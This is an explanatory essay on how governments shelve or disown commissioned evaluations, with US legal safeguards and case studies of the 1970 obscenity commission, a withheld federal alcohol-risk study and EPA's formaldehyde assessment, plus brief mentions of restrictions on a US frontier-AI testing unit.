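# Can governments shelve or disown the evaluations they commission? Cases, safeguards and the bodies that test frontier AI

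## What it means to shelve or disown an evaluation

A commissioned evaluation is a study of a policy, hazard or technology that a government orders and pays for, whether its own staff or outside contractors do it. Ministries order these studies to learn, for example, whether a training scheme raises earnings, at what dose a chemical causes cancer, or what harm a new technology could do if misused. Some countries have permanent organisations, called evaluation bodies, whose main job is to produce them. The results inform laws, budgets and safety limits, and sometimes embarrass the government that commissioned them.

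A government shelves an evaluation when it keeps a finished or nearly finished study from publication or official use, by refusal, delay or cancellation. It disowns an evaluation when it publicly rejects it, or withdraws official endorsement from it, after it has come out. Officials can also shelve a whole series at once. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the Trump administration told the US centre that tests frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) to stop publishing its assessments.

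### From order to release

How easily an evaluation can be cancelled depends on who ordered it. If an agency head asked for the study, that person or a successor can cancel it with a memo. If the legislature ordered it by statute, officials who cancel it break the law, although they can still start it late and spend little on it. The legislature itself can repeal the order or withhold the money.

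If outsiders are to do the work, agency staff then write a contract that sets the question, the method, the deadlines and who may publish. US procurement rules have long offered two standard clauses on publication. The general clause on data rights lets contractors publish what they produce unless the contract provides otherwise, while the clause for "special works" requires them to get written permission from the contracting officer, who signs for the government. Both clauses are publication rules, meaning laws, codes or contract terms that determine whether, when and by whom findings must be published.

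While evaluators are drafting, their superiors can hold back data, move staff to other work or narrow the question, so they seldom need to forbid anything. The draft then goes to review. Since 2005 the White House budget office has required US agencies to put influential scientific work through peer review before releasing it. Reviewers can rarely veto a study, but each round of comments takes months, and an agency can gain time by asking for another round without refusing to publish.

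Clearance is the step at which officials up the chain of command approve the final text, and it is usually when a politically accountable person first receives the complete document. No general US statute sets a deadline for clearance or requires anyone to explain a refusal, so officials have most of their power to shelve an evaluation at this stage. They largely lose that power after release. Work by federal employees carries no copyright inside the United States, so anyone may copy it, and an agency that later deletes the file from its website cannot recall the copies. A government unhappy with a published evaluation can still disown it.

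### Where disagreement ends

A government may read a study and still decide against what it suggests, and often should, without shelving or disowning it. An evaluation might find that a programme raises school attendance by two per cent, and a minister may accept the figure but think the money better spent on hospitals, a trade-off no evaluator can settle. US courts do, however, require agencies to explain the rules they make. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), it asked for a fuller justification when a new policy rests on facts that contradict the old findings. These duties bind agencies but not the president personally.

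Disagreeing with a study is harder to distinguish from disowning it, because some studies deserve to lose their endorsement. A new administration may honestly think its predecessor chose a weak method, and withdrawing a bad study is ordinary quality control. It helps to ask whether officials name an error that another expert could check, and whether they leave the study available for others to use.

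Some defend shelving on the grounds that half-finished findings can mislead and that an elected government answers for what the state publishes in its name. But shelving also lets a government choose which findings readers see. Suppose that five of ten evaluations of similar programmes find a benefit and the ministry publishes only those five. Readers who don't know about the other five see a perfect record, and those who suspect they exist can no longer trust any of the published ones. Disowning an evaluation does less harm in this respect, since readers can compare the study with the complaint about it.

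### What a successor inherits

An incoming administration takes over its predecessor's unfinished studies because the drafts, data and correspondence are records that belong to the agency, not to the appointees who ran it. The Federal Records Act lets an agency destroy such records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved, so a shelved study should at least survive, even if the agency never shows it to anyone.

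Contracts also carry over from one administration to the next, because the contractor's agreement is with the United States and not a particular president. Most federal contracts let the government end the work "for convenience", meaning without any fault by the contractor, whenever the contracting officer judges this to be in the government's interest. The contractor recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work already done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. A contractor that sues has to prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion, and if it succeeds, it will normally win money rather than an order to finish the study. An agency may likewise end a grant that no longer serves the agency's priorities, if the law and the terms of the award allow it.

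Employees who wrote a shelved study have somewhat more protection than the study itself. Since 2012, US whistleblower law has protected federal employees who disclose the censorship of research or technical analysis, if they reasonably believe that the censorship causes a serious wrong such as a breach of law or a substantial danger to public health. This protection does not extend to employees who merely think the public should read their work, or to those who give classified material to a newspaper.

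### What freedom-of-information law reaches

Outsiders can try to get a shelved study through the Freedom of Information Act, in force since 1967. Anyone may request records from a federal agency and may sue if the agency refuses. The agency has twenty working days to respond. The act does not apply to Congress, the courts or the president's closest advisers, and a requester cannot use it to make an agency finish a study. The act may also not cover work held by outside researchers. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court refused doctors the raw data of a federally funded diabetes trial because the researchers held the data and the agency had never obtained them. Congress later made some grant data available, mainly where an agency had relied on the findings in making rules.

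Nine exemptions limit the right further, and two of them bear directly on evaluations. Agencies may withhold internal documents that were written before a decision ("predecisional") and formed part of the discussion leading to it ("deliberative"). This is meant to protect candour, since staff who expect publication may soften their advice. An agency must still release facts that it can separate from the advice. Since 2016, it has also had to foresee some actual harm from disclosure before withholding a document, and it can no longer withhold documents over twenty-five years old on these grounds.

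In *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the privilege let two wildlife agencies withhold draft opinions that senior officials had never approved. Staff had written the drafts about the harm that a proposed rule for cooling-water intakes, of the kind power stations use, would do to endangered species, and these proved to be their last opinions on that version of the rule. The Court added that labelling a document a draft is not enough to protect it, and that judges must ask whether the agency treated it as its final view. The ruling is still a problem for anyone seeking a shelved study, since officials can keep the study a draft by declining to approve it.

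The exemption for classified information covers material that officials have properly classified under an executive order to protect national defence or foreign policy. President Obama's 2009 order barred them from classifying anything to hide an error or avoid embarrassment. Judges may review a classification, but they usually defer to the government's predictions of harm. An agency may sometimes decline even to confirm that a document exists.

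Requests for records sometimes work. In September 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested, and sued for, records of the undisclosed framework the US government uses to evaluate frontier AI models. The government promptly handed over 132 pages. The commentator Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

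### Four protections

If access after the fact is this uncertain, evaluators depend mostly on whatever protection they had beforehand. People often call a body "independent" when it has only one of four separate safeguards.

A body has statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it and sets its duties, so an executive order alone cannot lawfully end it. Statutory footing does not guarantee the body staff, money or permission to publish.

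A duty to report requires someone to deliver findings, usually to the legislature and by a set date. It matters who holds the duty, because Congress often gives it to a cabinet secretary, who may want to shelve the report. Missing the deadline seldom carries a penalty.

A right to publish without approval removes the clearance step. In 1977 Congress gave this right to the head of the Energy Information Administration, the US energy statistics agency. The administrator can publish the agency's technical reports without any other official approving their substance, but the president can dismiss the administrator at any time.

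Protecting the head of an evaluation body from dismissal is a separate matter, and a fixed term does not necessarily do it. The US Commissioner of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but the president can end it early, as President Trump did in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. The Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, is much safer, with a fifteen-year term and removal only by Congress. Lawyers use the term "statutory independence" when the law protects an evaluator's decisions through rules like these on publishing and dismissal.

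### The obscenity commission, 1967 to 1970

In *Public Law 90-100* (1967), the U.S. Congress created a Commission on Obscenity and Pornography to study, among other things, whether such material caused antisocial behaviour. The president would appoint its eighteen members, who would elect their own chairman, hire staff outside the normal civil-service rules and contract directly with universities for research. Congress required the commission itself to report to both the president and Congress by 31 January 1970. The commission would cease to exist ten days after delivering its final report.

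President Johnson named the commission's members in January 1968. Richard Nixon, who succeeded him a year later, made only one appointment, to fill a vacancy, according to the Nixon Library's *FG 95 (Commission on Obscenity and Pornography)*. He chose Charles Keating, the founder of the campaign group Citizens for Decent Literature.

The report came closer to being shelved than its later fame suggests. *Obscenity and pornography* (Gould, 2010), a history thesis that draws heavily on press coverage of the time, describes commissioners leaking parts of the draft because they feared that political pressure would bury it or water it down. Keating sued to stop publication, and on 9 September 1970 a federal judge issued a temporary restraining order. By then the working deadline was 30 September, and a report that missed it had, in a phrase Gould takes from the *New York Times*, an "excellent chance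 of ending up on a shelf". The White House backed the suit and lent Keating a speechwriter, Patrick Buchanan, to help with his dissent. The chairman, the law dean William Lockhart, argued that the commission could not work unless its deliberations and drafts stayed secret, much as agencies argue for the deliberative exemption. The two men settled, with Keating getting the documents he wanted and time to write, and the report came out on the last permitted day with 117 pages of his dissent.

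The Commission on Obscenity and Pornography (1970) found no evidence that explicit material played a significant role in causing crime. It recommended repealing the laws against selling such material to consenting adults, while keeping controls on sales to the young, public display and unsolicited mail. Twelve members voted for the recommendations, five dissented and one abstained.

Politicians of both parties were appalled, and on 13 October the Senate voted 60 to 5 to reject and condemn the report, though the vote had no legal force. On 24 October Nixon, in *Statement About the Report of the Commission on Obscenity and Pornography* (1970), pointed out that the commission dated from "a previous administration", called its conclusions "morally bankrupt" and declared, "I totally reject its report." Lockhart replied, in The Harvard Crimson's *Nixon's Rejection Of Porno Report Draws Criticism*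 (1970), that the commission's task had been to make scientific studies, not to reach the administration's conclusions. NCTE (1970), the national council of English teachers, deplored attacks that had begun before the full report was known.

Part of this was simply disagreement. Nixon had every right to keep the obscenity laws, and his postmaster general correctly remarked that the findings did not bind the president, Congress or the courts. But Nixon also dismissed the evidence without naming a flaw in any study. He argued that if filthy books did no lasting harm to character, then great books could do it no good, a conclusion he said "10 minutes of common sense" would refute. His tone was very different eighteen months later, when Nixon (1972), in *Statement About the Report of the Commission on Population Growth*, thanked that commission's members for "a valuable public service" and then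 said where he disagreed with them, above all on abortion.

Of the four protections, the obscenity commission had two, a basis in statute and a duty to report. The act gave it no express right to publish and did not limit the president's power to remove members. The report seems to have survived because the commission itself had to submit it, and to Congress as well as the president, so Nixon never held the only copy and nobody needed his signature. The commission's short life probably helped. Under the ten-day rule, it had already dissolved when the Senate voted, so there was no budget to cut and no chairman to dismiss.

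So the report was disowned but not shelved. The Government Printing Office issued all 646 pages. A House subcommittee held hearings on it that November, and the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service printed them as *Obscenity in the Mail* (1970). In 1973, as Gould notes, Justice William O. Douglas cited the report in his dissent in *Miller v. California*, in which the Supreme Court majority set a new test for obscenity.

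## The US alcohol and health study, 2022 to 2026

Six scientists wrote the Alcohol Intake and Health Study for the Biden administration. Unlike the obscenity commission, they had no right to deliver their report to Congress themselves, and the Trump administration never issued the final version.

The study concerned the Dietary Guidelines for Americans. By law, the secretaries of agriculture and health must publish these every five years and base them on the "preponderance" of current scientific knowledge. The 2020 edition advised men to have at most two drinks a day and women at most one. A standard drink contains 14 grams of pure alcohol, the amount in a 12-ounce beer. The advisers who reviewed the evidence for that edition never finished their work on alcohol, but warned that light drinking might be riskier than people had assumed.

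### Two studies for one set of guidelines

In April 2022 the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Prevention of Underage Drinking approved the health department's new study. Congress had set up this committee of federal agencies to curb drinking by minors. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a branch of the health department, led the work. Six outside scientists, three based in the United States and three in Canada, would pass their findings to a subcommittee of agency staff. According to the plan on SAMHSA's website, the findings would then feed into a 2025 report to Congress on underage drinking, which the two departments would use for their advice on alcohol.

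Congress ordered its own study that December. It gave the agriculture secretary $1.3 million to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private nonprofit that advises the government, to answer eight questions about alcohol and health. The House Oversight Committee (2026), which later investigated the health department's study, reprints the law. Congress asked for a balanced panel without conflicts of interest and told the Academies to report to both Congress and the two secretaries within eighteen months. The Academies published their report in December 2024, about six months late, and needed no official's clearance.

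### How the panel estimated the risk

The six scientists estimated a person's lifetime chance of dying from alcohol at different levels of weekly drinking. Their January 2025 draft, *Scientific Findings of the Alcohol Intake & Health Study for Public Comment* (Shield, Keyes and colleagues, 2025), reports that they screened 7,294 publications and kept 56 systematic reviews. Groups of specialists then chose the best estimate of relative risk for each disease, meaning a drinker's risk divided by that of someone who has never drunk. For a man who has one drink a day, the relative risk is 1.51 for oesophageal cancer (51 per cent higher) and 0.92 for ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery (8 per cent lower).

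The panel combined these figures with US death records. For each year of life, it calculated how many deaths from each cause a given intake would add or prevent, then weighted the total by the share of people still alive at that age. It added up these yearly results to get the lifetime risk. Because survey respondents report drinking only about half of the alcohol that shops sell, the panel also scaled up the survey data.

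On these calculations, the lifetime risk of an alcohol-caused death passes 1 in 1,000 for men who have more than 6.5 drinks a week and women who have more than 7. It passes 1 in 100 for both sexes at 8.5 drinks a week. The table gives the draft's estimates of alcohol-caused deaths per 1,000 people, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. A minus sign means fewer deaths than among lifetime abstainers.

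| Drinks a week | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16.3 (−46.6 to 11.4) | −14.8 (−34.0 to 5.6) |
| 3 | −10.6 (−40.9 to 16.4) | −10.9 (−30.3 to 10.6) |
| 7 | 1.7 (−28.8 to 29.1) | 0.2 (−19.4 to 21.9) |
| 14 | 39.3 (9.6 to 69.6) | 40.5 (18.5 to 63.3) |
| 21 | 68.9 (37.5 to 101.2) | 82.4 (57.8 to 108.5) |

The finding about two drinks a day is much firmer than the one about one drink a day. At 14 drinks a week, the whole interval lies above zero, and the central estimate is about 1 in 25. At 7 drinks a week, the interval runs from a large benefit to a large harm, so the 1 in 1,000 threshold is very uncertain. For men, it could lie anywhere from under one drink a week to 13.5. The risk climbs steeply from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 because harm and apparent benefit cancel out just below seven drinks a week, and a fairly steady rise from near zero multiplies the net risk quickly.

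Below that point, the central estimates favour light drinkers, though not by enough to rule out chance. Nearly all the apparent benefit comes after age seventy, while people under forty face some added risk even at one or two drinks a week.

The 1 in 25 figure in the draft is the risk of an alcohol-caused death at any age, though news reports often describe it as the risk of dying "prematurely". The panel defined premature deaths as those before age seventy, and the risk of such a death for men at two drinks a day is 24.3 per 1,000, or about 1 in 41.

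### Why the Academies reached a different answer

The Academies' panel concluded that moderate drinkers (men who have up to two drinks a day and women who have up to one) have a lower death rate than people who don't drink, mainly because fewer die of heart attacks and strokes. It found that breast cancer is slightly more common among women who drink moderately, but found too little evidence to link moderate drinking to other cancers. Rabin reports in *Federal report on linking alcohol consumption with cancer withdrawn* that the National Cancer Institute disagreed about the other cancers.

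The Academies compared deaths from all causes among moderate drinkers and non-drinkers, while the six scientists counted only deaths from conditions that alcohol is known to cause. The advantage of comparing all deaths is that nobody has to decide in advance which ones alcohol might affect. But moderate drinkers also tend to have healthy habits, and the benefits of those habits can be mistaken for effects of alcohol. Many people in the moderate group also drink well below its upper limit, which makes the limit look safer than it may be.

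Ned Calonge, the epidemiologist who chaired the Academies' panel, stood by its conclusions in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Health risks of alcohol accelerate after one drink a day, study finds* (2026) and noted that modelling studies have their own biases. The alcohol study is open to this criticism, because most of its relative risks come from the same kind of observational research, which healthy habits could also distort, and its answer depends on which estimates the specialists picked. Calonge added that he didn't think anyone should start drinking for their health.

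The two studies disagree less than the headlines suggested. Neither shows a danger at a few drinks a week. They conflict mainly over men who have two drinks a day, whom the Academies counted as moderate drinkers. The six scientists estimated that alcohol would kill about 1 in 25 of these men.

### What became of the final report

The health department released the draft for public comment in mid-January 2025, days before President Trump took office. The scientists later submitted a final version. Three of them told Vox that they learned in August 2025 that the administration did not intend to publish it. Rabin reports that they also heard it would not go to Congress as planned, although the full draft was still on the department's website in early September. According to Particle's *Federal Alcohol-Harm Study Won’t Be Released, Researchers Say*, a summary of reporting by the health news site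 STAT, a spokesperson said at the time that the study had gone to both departments for consideration but would not say whether they would publish it.

The new guidelines appeared in January 2026. They advise Americans to consume "less alcohol for better overall health" and give no daily limit for either sex.

On 9 June 2026 the scientists published the study themselves in Rutgers University's *Journal of Studies on Alcohol and Drugs*. The journal's press release, *New Research Links Even Low Alcohol Consumption to Cancer, Heart Disease* (Newswire, 2026), lists twenty-five authors, including all six members of the original panel. The thresholds HealthDay reports from the published paper match those in the draft. The authors now argue for a limit of one drink a day for adults who already drink.

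The Daily Beast reports that the department's spokeswoman, Emily Hilliard, told the *Washington Post* it was "inaccurate" to call the study shelved. She told the Associated Press that officials had reviewed it alongside the rest of the evidence, according to Ungar and Swenson (2026), in *New study recommends 1 alcoholic drink per day*. That may well be true, but officials can review a study and still shelve it. The department did not release the finished report, which it had planned to send to Congress.

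Robert Vincent, the official who led the project, lost his job in April 2025 during mass layoffs at the agency. He says he was "asked to kill the study" and refused, and he believes he lost his job because its findings threatened the alcohol industry. The department did not respond to either claim when reporters asked. The layoffs reached far beyond his office, so the timing alone doesn't show that he is right.

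The scientists could realistically publish the study themselves because they worked for universities and research institutes, not the government, and had built their estimates mostly from published studies and national statistics. The draft was already public, so officials had little left to keep secret. But the paper came out five months after the guidelines it was meant to inform, and as a journal article it lacked the standing of an official report to Congress.

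### The case against the study

The alcohol industry attacked the study throughout and, in public comments on the draft, urged officials to rely on the Academies alone. The Republican-led House Oversight Committee made the fullest criticism, calling the study duplicative, unlawful and biased and recommending in January 2026 that it stay an unfinished draft. A few months earlier, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) had argued that the administration was right to be sceptical because the process had been flawed from the start.

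The committee's complaint about duplication is weaker than it sounds. By the committee's own dates, the Biden administration approved its study eight months before Congress gave the job to the Academies, although the committee writes that Congress had "already" done so. The committee also claims that Congress twice made the Academies the only permitted source, but Congress did this only once. In March 2024 it told the two secretaries to "consider" the Academies' findings, which left them free to consider others. It said that they "shall only consider" those findings in November 2025, ten months after the draft came out. Still, officials knew from December 2022 that a second study was coming and carried on. Two teams using different methods can be worth the money on a disputed question, but someone then has to reconcile their answers, which nobody did in this case.

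The critics are more persuasive on authority. A committee on underage drinking is an odd body to advise adults on how much to drink. To link the study to underage drinking, the draft cites research finding that teenagers drink more in states where adults binge more, and it includes a separate estimate for people aged 15 to 20, but most of its results concern adults. The health department has broad powers to fund research and could probably have ordered the study in its own name, but its choice of this committee gave opponents an easy argument about jurisdiction.

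The choice of scientists also invited suspicion. According to the House committee, the person largely responsible for picking them worked for a contractor and sat on the board of the US Alcohol Policy Alliance, which campaigns to reduce the harms of alcohol. Two of the six, Kevin Shield and Timothy Naimi, had helped to write Canada's strict 2023 drinking guidance. Shield had also led *Lifetime Risk of Alcohol-Attributable Death and Disability* (Shield, Churchill and colleagues, 2022), the Canadian forerunner of the new calculations. Minutes from March 2023 record a plan to follow "the Canadian approach".

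Choosing a method in advance is normal, but hiring the people who developed it makes a different answer less likely. The House committee goes much further and alleges that the panel had already decided that no amount of alcohol is safe. The draft doesn't fit that allegation very well, since it puts the lowest risk among drinkers at one drink a week and finds no significant overall harm at seven a week. The committee also says little about the calculations and spends most of its report on the scientists' earlier work and public remarks. Critics on the other side made a similar complaint about the Academies' panel, because some of its members had financial ties to the alcohol industry.

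The committee's most damaging evidence concerns secrecy. Minutes from April 2024 show staff discussing whether to keep all their material from being released under freedom-of-information requests by marking it "pre-decisional and deliberative", the wording of the exemption for internal advice. The Biden administration gave the House committee 2,561 pages, only 31 of which the committee considered relevant to its request, and did not fully comply with a subpoena.

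### Use and publication

These objections partly justify not using the study. From November 2025, Congress required the secretaries to consider only the Academies' findings on alcohol. Even before then, they could reasonably have given more weight to the review that Congress had ordered. But a preference for the Academies' review doesn't explain why the guidelines dropped daily limits. The Academies had studied moderate drinking as the old guidelines defined it, and their findings could have supported keeping the old limits. The six scientists' findings supported a lower limit for men.

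The objections don't justify withholding the final report. Congress restricted what the secretaries could consider when writing the guidelines, but the clause does not mention publication. If the panel was lopsided, other experts had more reason to see its finished work and the changes it had made after public comment. The department might fairly have worried about seeming to endorse a study that it thought the committee had no authority to run, but it could have published the report with a preface stating that objection.

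## The US chemical assessment of formaldehyde, 1997 to 2026

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) assessment of formaldehyde stalled at nearly every step, whereas the alcohol study stalled at the last one, after the scientists had finished. EPA staff began updating the agency's findings on formaldehyde in the late 1990s and published the result in August 2024. In December 2025, under a new administration, EPA proposed to stop using the assessment's main numbers.

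Formaldehyde is a colourless, strong-smelling gas. Manufacturers use it to make plywood, particleboard and many household products, so people often breathe small amounts of it at home.

### What a toxicity assessment concludes

EPA created the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) in 1985 to make its offices more consistent in judging how toxic chemicals are. In an IRIS assessment, scientists first decide what harm a chemical can do. For cancer, they pick one of five descriptions, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

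They then estimate how the harm grows with the dose, which for a gas usually yields two numbers. The reference concentration is the level in air that people could breathe all their lives without appreciable risk of illnesses other than cancer. The unit risk is the extra chance of cancer from a lifetime of breathing air that contains one microgram of the chemical per cubic metre. If the unit risk is 1 in 100,000 and a town's air contains three micrograms per cubic metre, each lifelong resident has an extra risk of about 3 in 100,000.

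These numbers have no legal force by themselves, but many regulators start from them. Regulators combine them with estimates of how much of the chemical people take in, then weigh cost and feasibility before they limit, for example, a factory's emissions. By 2008 IRIS covered about 540 chemicals, and users in EPA, the states and other countries consulted it about nine million times a year, according to *Chemical Assessments* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

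Congress never authorised IRIS in statute, as EPA's deputy administrator noted in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026), the memo that ended the programme. In 1996 the agency moved the work from the offices that write regulations to its Office of Research and Development. *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that EPA's website called this placement "intentional" because it kept the scientists independent of the colleagues who set standards. That independence depended on an organisational structure that the agency's head could change. The US centre for testing AI models, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is in much the same position.

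### Waiting for one more study

IRIS had a unit risk for formaldehyde, but EPA had last revised it in 1991, using data from the 1980s. GAO dates the start of the update to 1997. In 2003 and 2004, while staff were drafting, two federal institutes published follow-up studies of about 26,000 and 11,000 industrial workers. Earlier research had linked formaldehyde to cancer of the nasopharynx, the upper throat behind the nose, and the new studies suggested that it might also cause leukaemia. In the larger study, by the National Cancer Institute, leukaemia deaths rose with exposure.

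In November 2004 James Inhofe, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee that oversees EPA, asked the agency to hold its assessment until the institute had updated that study. He expected the update to take at most eighteen months. EPA agreed, and the update came out in 2009.

This wait had a scientific rationale, because longer follow-up provides more deaths to analyse and makes it easier to tell whether exposure and cancer are linked. GAO accepted that a major study may occasionally justify a pause, and this one arguably qualified. But GAO thought EPA should generally use the best science available at the time, as it had in the 1990s. EPA could have published an assessment based on the existing data and revised it when the update arrived.

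Meanwhile, EPA's air office rejected the old value as out of date when it wrote a 2004 rule on emissions from plywood plants. It instead used an estimate from an industry-funded institute that put formaldehyde's potency about 2,400 times lower. EPA's own assessment scientists found numerous problems with that estimate. The air office used it to exempt some plants, and in 2007 a federal appeals court struck down the rule because the Clean Air Act did not allow the exemptions.

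### Reviews without a deadline

From 2004 the White House budget office also had other federal agencies review IRIS drafts, at first for selected chemicals and soon for all of them. By 2007 EPA staff could not send a draft to outside scientists or publish the final text until the budget office told them verbally that they had dealt with the comments. Some of these agencies had money at stake. The Defense Department, for instance, could face large cleanup bills at its bases if EPA found a chemical more dangerous than it had previously judged.

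GAO found that the budget office set no deadline for these reviews, gave EPA no written procedures and did not identify the legal authority it was using. It kept the review comments secret, treating them as internal deliberations. Sixteen drafts had completed the first round by December 2007, and twelve of them had spent at least six months in it. The budget office also told EPA to abandon five assessments of short-term exposure without giving a reason. In fiscal years 2006 and 2007, EPA sent the budget office thirty-two drafts and finished four assessments.

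The assessment of naphthalene, a component of jet fuel, shows how one delay leads to another. EPA started work in 2002 and had a draft ready for outside review in 2004. The Defense Department and the budget office objected and suggested waiting for more research. EPA held the outside review anyway, then convened a second panel because the budget office insisted. The second panel concluded that the research the office wanted would take too long. By then another part of the assessment was out of date, so EPA widened the project. Six years after starting, staff were drafting again and had to read new studies and repeat every review.

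The budget office said it wanted to improve the assessments, and EPA officials told GAO some of the comments were valuable. But because the comments stayed secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether a change to an assessment came from a toxicologist's correction or a department's worry about its budget.

The formaldehyde assessment was still being drafted in 2008, so these reviews don't explain its first decade. In 2009 EPA took over coordinating the reviews, and GAO later praised it for publishing other agencies' comments, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *GAO Releases New Report on IRIS*.

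### The draft of 2010 and the review of 2011

EPA released a draft assessment of formaldehyde in 2010 and asked the National Academies to review it. In 2011 the Academies' committee reported "recurring methodologic problems" (quoted in the timeline in Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety*). EPA had not clearly explained how it chose studies or weighed conflicting ones, so another scientist could not easily have checked its reasoning. The committee agreed that formaldehyde causes cancers of the nose and upper throat but found that EPA had not made its case on leukaemia.

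The defence that delay was quality control holds up well here, and it justifies a substantial rewrite, though not an open-ended one. The committee also proposed changes to IRIS as a whole, but it did not want EPA to delay the formaldehyde assessment while making them. According to the same timeline, EPA began its revisions only in 2014. That year another Academies committee reached its own unequivocal conclusion that formaldehyde causes cancer in humans, according to a later National Academies review.

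### A finished draft, withheld

By late 2017 EPA staff had a new draft that they considered ready for outside review. The agency had already hired the National Academies to do that review, according to *In a Win for Public Health, EPA Restores Assessment of Toxic Formaldehyde*, a statement by the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund. Scott Pruitt, whom President Trump had appointed to run EPA, told a Senate hearing in January 2018 that he too understood the draft to be ready. The agency did not release it during the rest of Trump's first term.

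In *GAO affirms the Trump EPA's political manipulation of the IRIS formaldehyde assessment*, Denison accused political appointees with conflicts of interest of burying the draft. He worked for the Environmental Defense Fund and his language is heated, but GAO's 2019 report supports the outline of his account. In 2018 the research office's leaders barred IRIS staff from releasing documents unless the head of a regulatory office formally asked for them. EPA's list of assessments to pursue, issued that December, did not include formaldehyde.

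Officials could argue that Congress had strengthened the main chemicals law in 2016, that EPA would soon have to evaluate formaldehyde under it, and that the agency shouldn't do the work twice. This was a reason to avoid extra work, but it didn't show that the draft had faults comparable to those found in 2011. The next step was review by the National Academies, so officials who doubted the science could have sent the draft to the experts they had already hired. By holding it back, they delayed the review that would have checked its quality.

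### What the assessment found

EPA restarted the work under President Biden and released a draft in April 2022. In August 2023 the National Academies found that the draft followed their earlier advice and that the evidence supported its findings on both hazard and dose, according to *Formaldehyde a carcinogen, panel says, but chemical group challenges findings* (Adams, 2023).

EPA published the final assessment on 20 August 2024. Its scientists concluded that breathing formaldehyde can cause nasopharyngeal cancer, sinonasal cancer (in the nasal cavity and sinuses) and myeloid leukaemia. They set the reference concentration at 7 micrograms per cubic metre, according to AIHA's *EPA Releases Toxicological Review of Formaldehyde* (2024). The unit risk, which covers only nasopharyngeal cancer, is about 1.1 in 100,000 for each microgram per cubic metre breathed over a lifetime. The scientists had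 "medium" confidence in this estimate, according to E&E News' *EPA doubles down on link between formaldehyde and cancer*. Lifetime exposure at the reference concentration would therefore add a nasopharyngeal cancer risk of roughly 8 in 100,000.

The unit risk that EPA had been trying to replace since 1997 was about 1.3 in 100,000. By 2008, an EPA official had told GAO that an update using the new worker studies would probably produce a number close to the old one. In the extra years, the agency explained its method better and strengthened its case on leukaemia, but the figure that regulators use to calculate cancer risk barely changed.

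Manufacturers rejected the result. The American Chemistry Council's *EPA's Final Formaldehyde IRIS Assessment Ignores Peer Reviews and Best Available Science* (2024) called the assessment unfit for regulatory decisions and said EPA had not acted on fundamental criticism from several review bodies.

### Replacing the cancer numbers

As Biden's term ended, EPA used the IRIS numbers in an evaluation under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the chemicals law that Congress strengthened in 2016. The act requires the agency to decide whether chemicals already on the market pose an "unreasonable risk", and EPA found that formaldehyde did.

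On 3 December 2025 the agency, by then under the second Trump administration, released a draft revision. It kept the overall finding but proposed to drop both IRIS numbers, according to Zaleski (2026), in *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA*. EPA would instead rely on sensory irritation, the stinging of the eyes, nose and throat soon after exposure. The change would raise the amount workers may breathe and remove the finding of unreasonable risk for some long-term, low-dose indoor exposures, as Mondaq's *EPA Draft Risk Calculation Of Formaldehyde Marks Potential Shift In Regulatory Priorities* explains.

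Scientists disagree about whether formaldehyde causes cancer only at doses high enough to irritate and damage tissue. If it does, a limit that prevents irritation also prevents cancer. A European Union committee took a related view, concluding that formaldehyde is a cancer hazard only above a threshold dose. But if the gas can mutate DNA at lower doses, people could breathe a harmful amount for years and feel nothing. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, raised this objection in comments to EPA. A group of states made a similar one, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes EPA's Backtracking on Formaldehyde Risk*.

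EPA handled this disagreement more openly than the 2017 suspension, since it published the draft, gave reasons and took comments until February 2026. But its reasons are incomplete. It cites two federal advisory committees that doubted whether the IRIS values met the act's scientific standards. One of them, the Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, met in May 2024 to review a draft of the risk evaluation (EPA 2024), while the National Academies reviewed the IRIS assessment itself. The committee may still be right, but EPA needs to explain why the committee's doubts outweigh the Academies' support.

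The evaluation may also have to change again because a federal appeals court held in September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, that the act requires a separate risk decision for each use of a chemical. Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) reports that in November EPA sent the White House budget office a rule containing this requirement.

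### The end of IRIS

The administration also took apart the programme that had produced the numbers. In January 2025 more than eighty industry groups asked the new administrator, Lee Zeldin, to stop regulators from relying on the research office's chemical assessments, according to Inside Climate News' *Dismantling of EPA's Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal*. That July he announced that he would dismantle the whole office. In September EPA began moving the office's scientists elsewhere, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026).

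In his memo of 27 April 2026, Fotouhi told the regulatory offices to do their own toxicity assessments and to review past decisions that had used IRIS values. He encouraged states and other outside users to do the same. He also ordered a disclaimer on the IRIS website warning that the values are not necessarily meant as regulatory limits.

His main argument is that scientists who assess a chemical must decide how cautious to be where evidence is lacking. Because that is partly a policy choice, he says the office that applies a given law should make it. The argument has some merit, and EPA's pesticides programme already does its own assessments. But an office that has to write and defend an expensive rule also has a reason to prefer a lower estimate of risk. In 2004, EPA's air office chose its own estimate for the plywood rule over the objections of the agency's assessment scientists.

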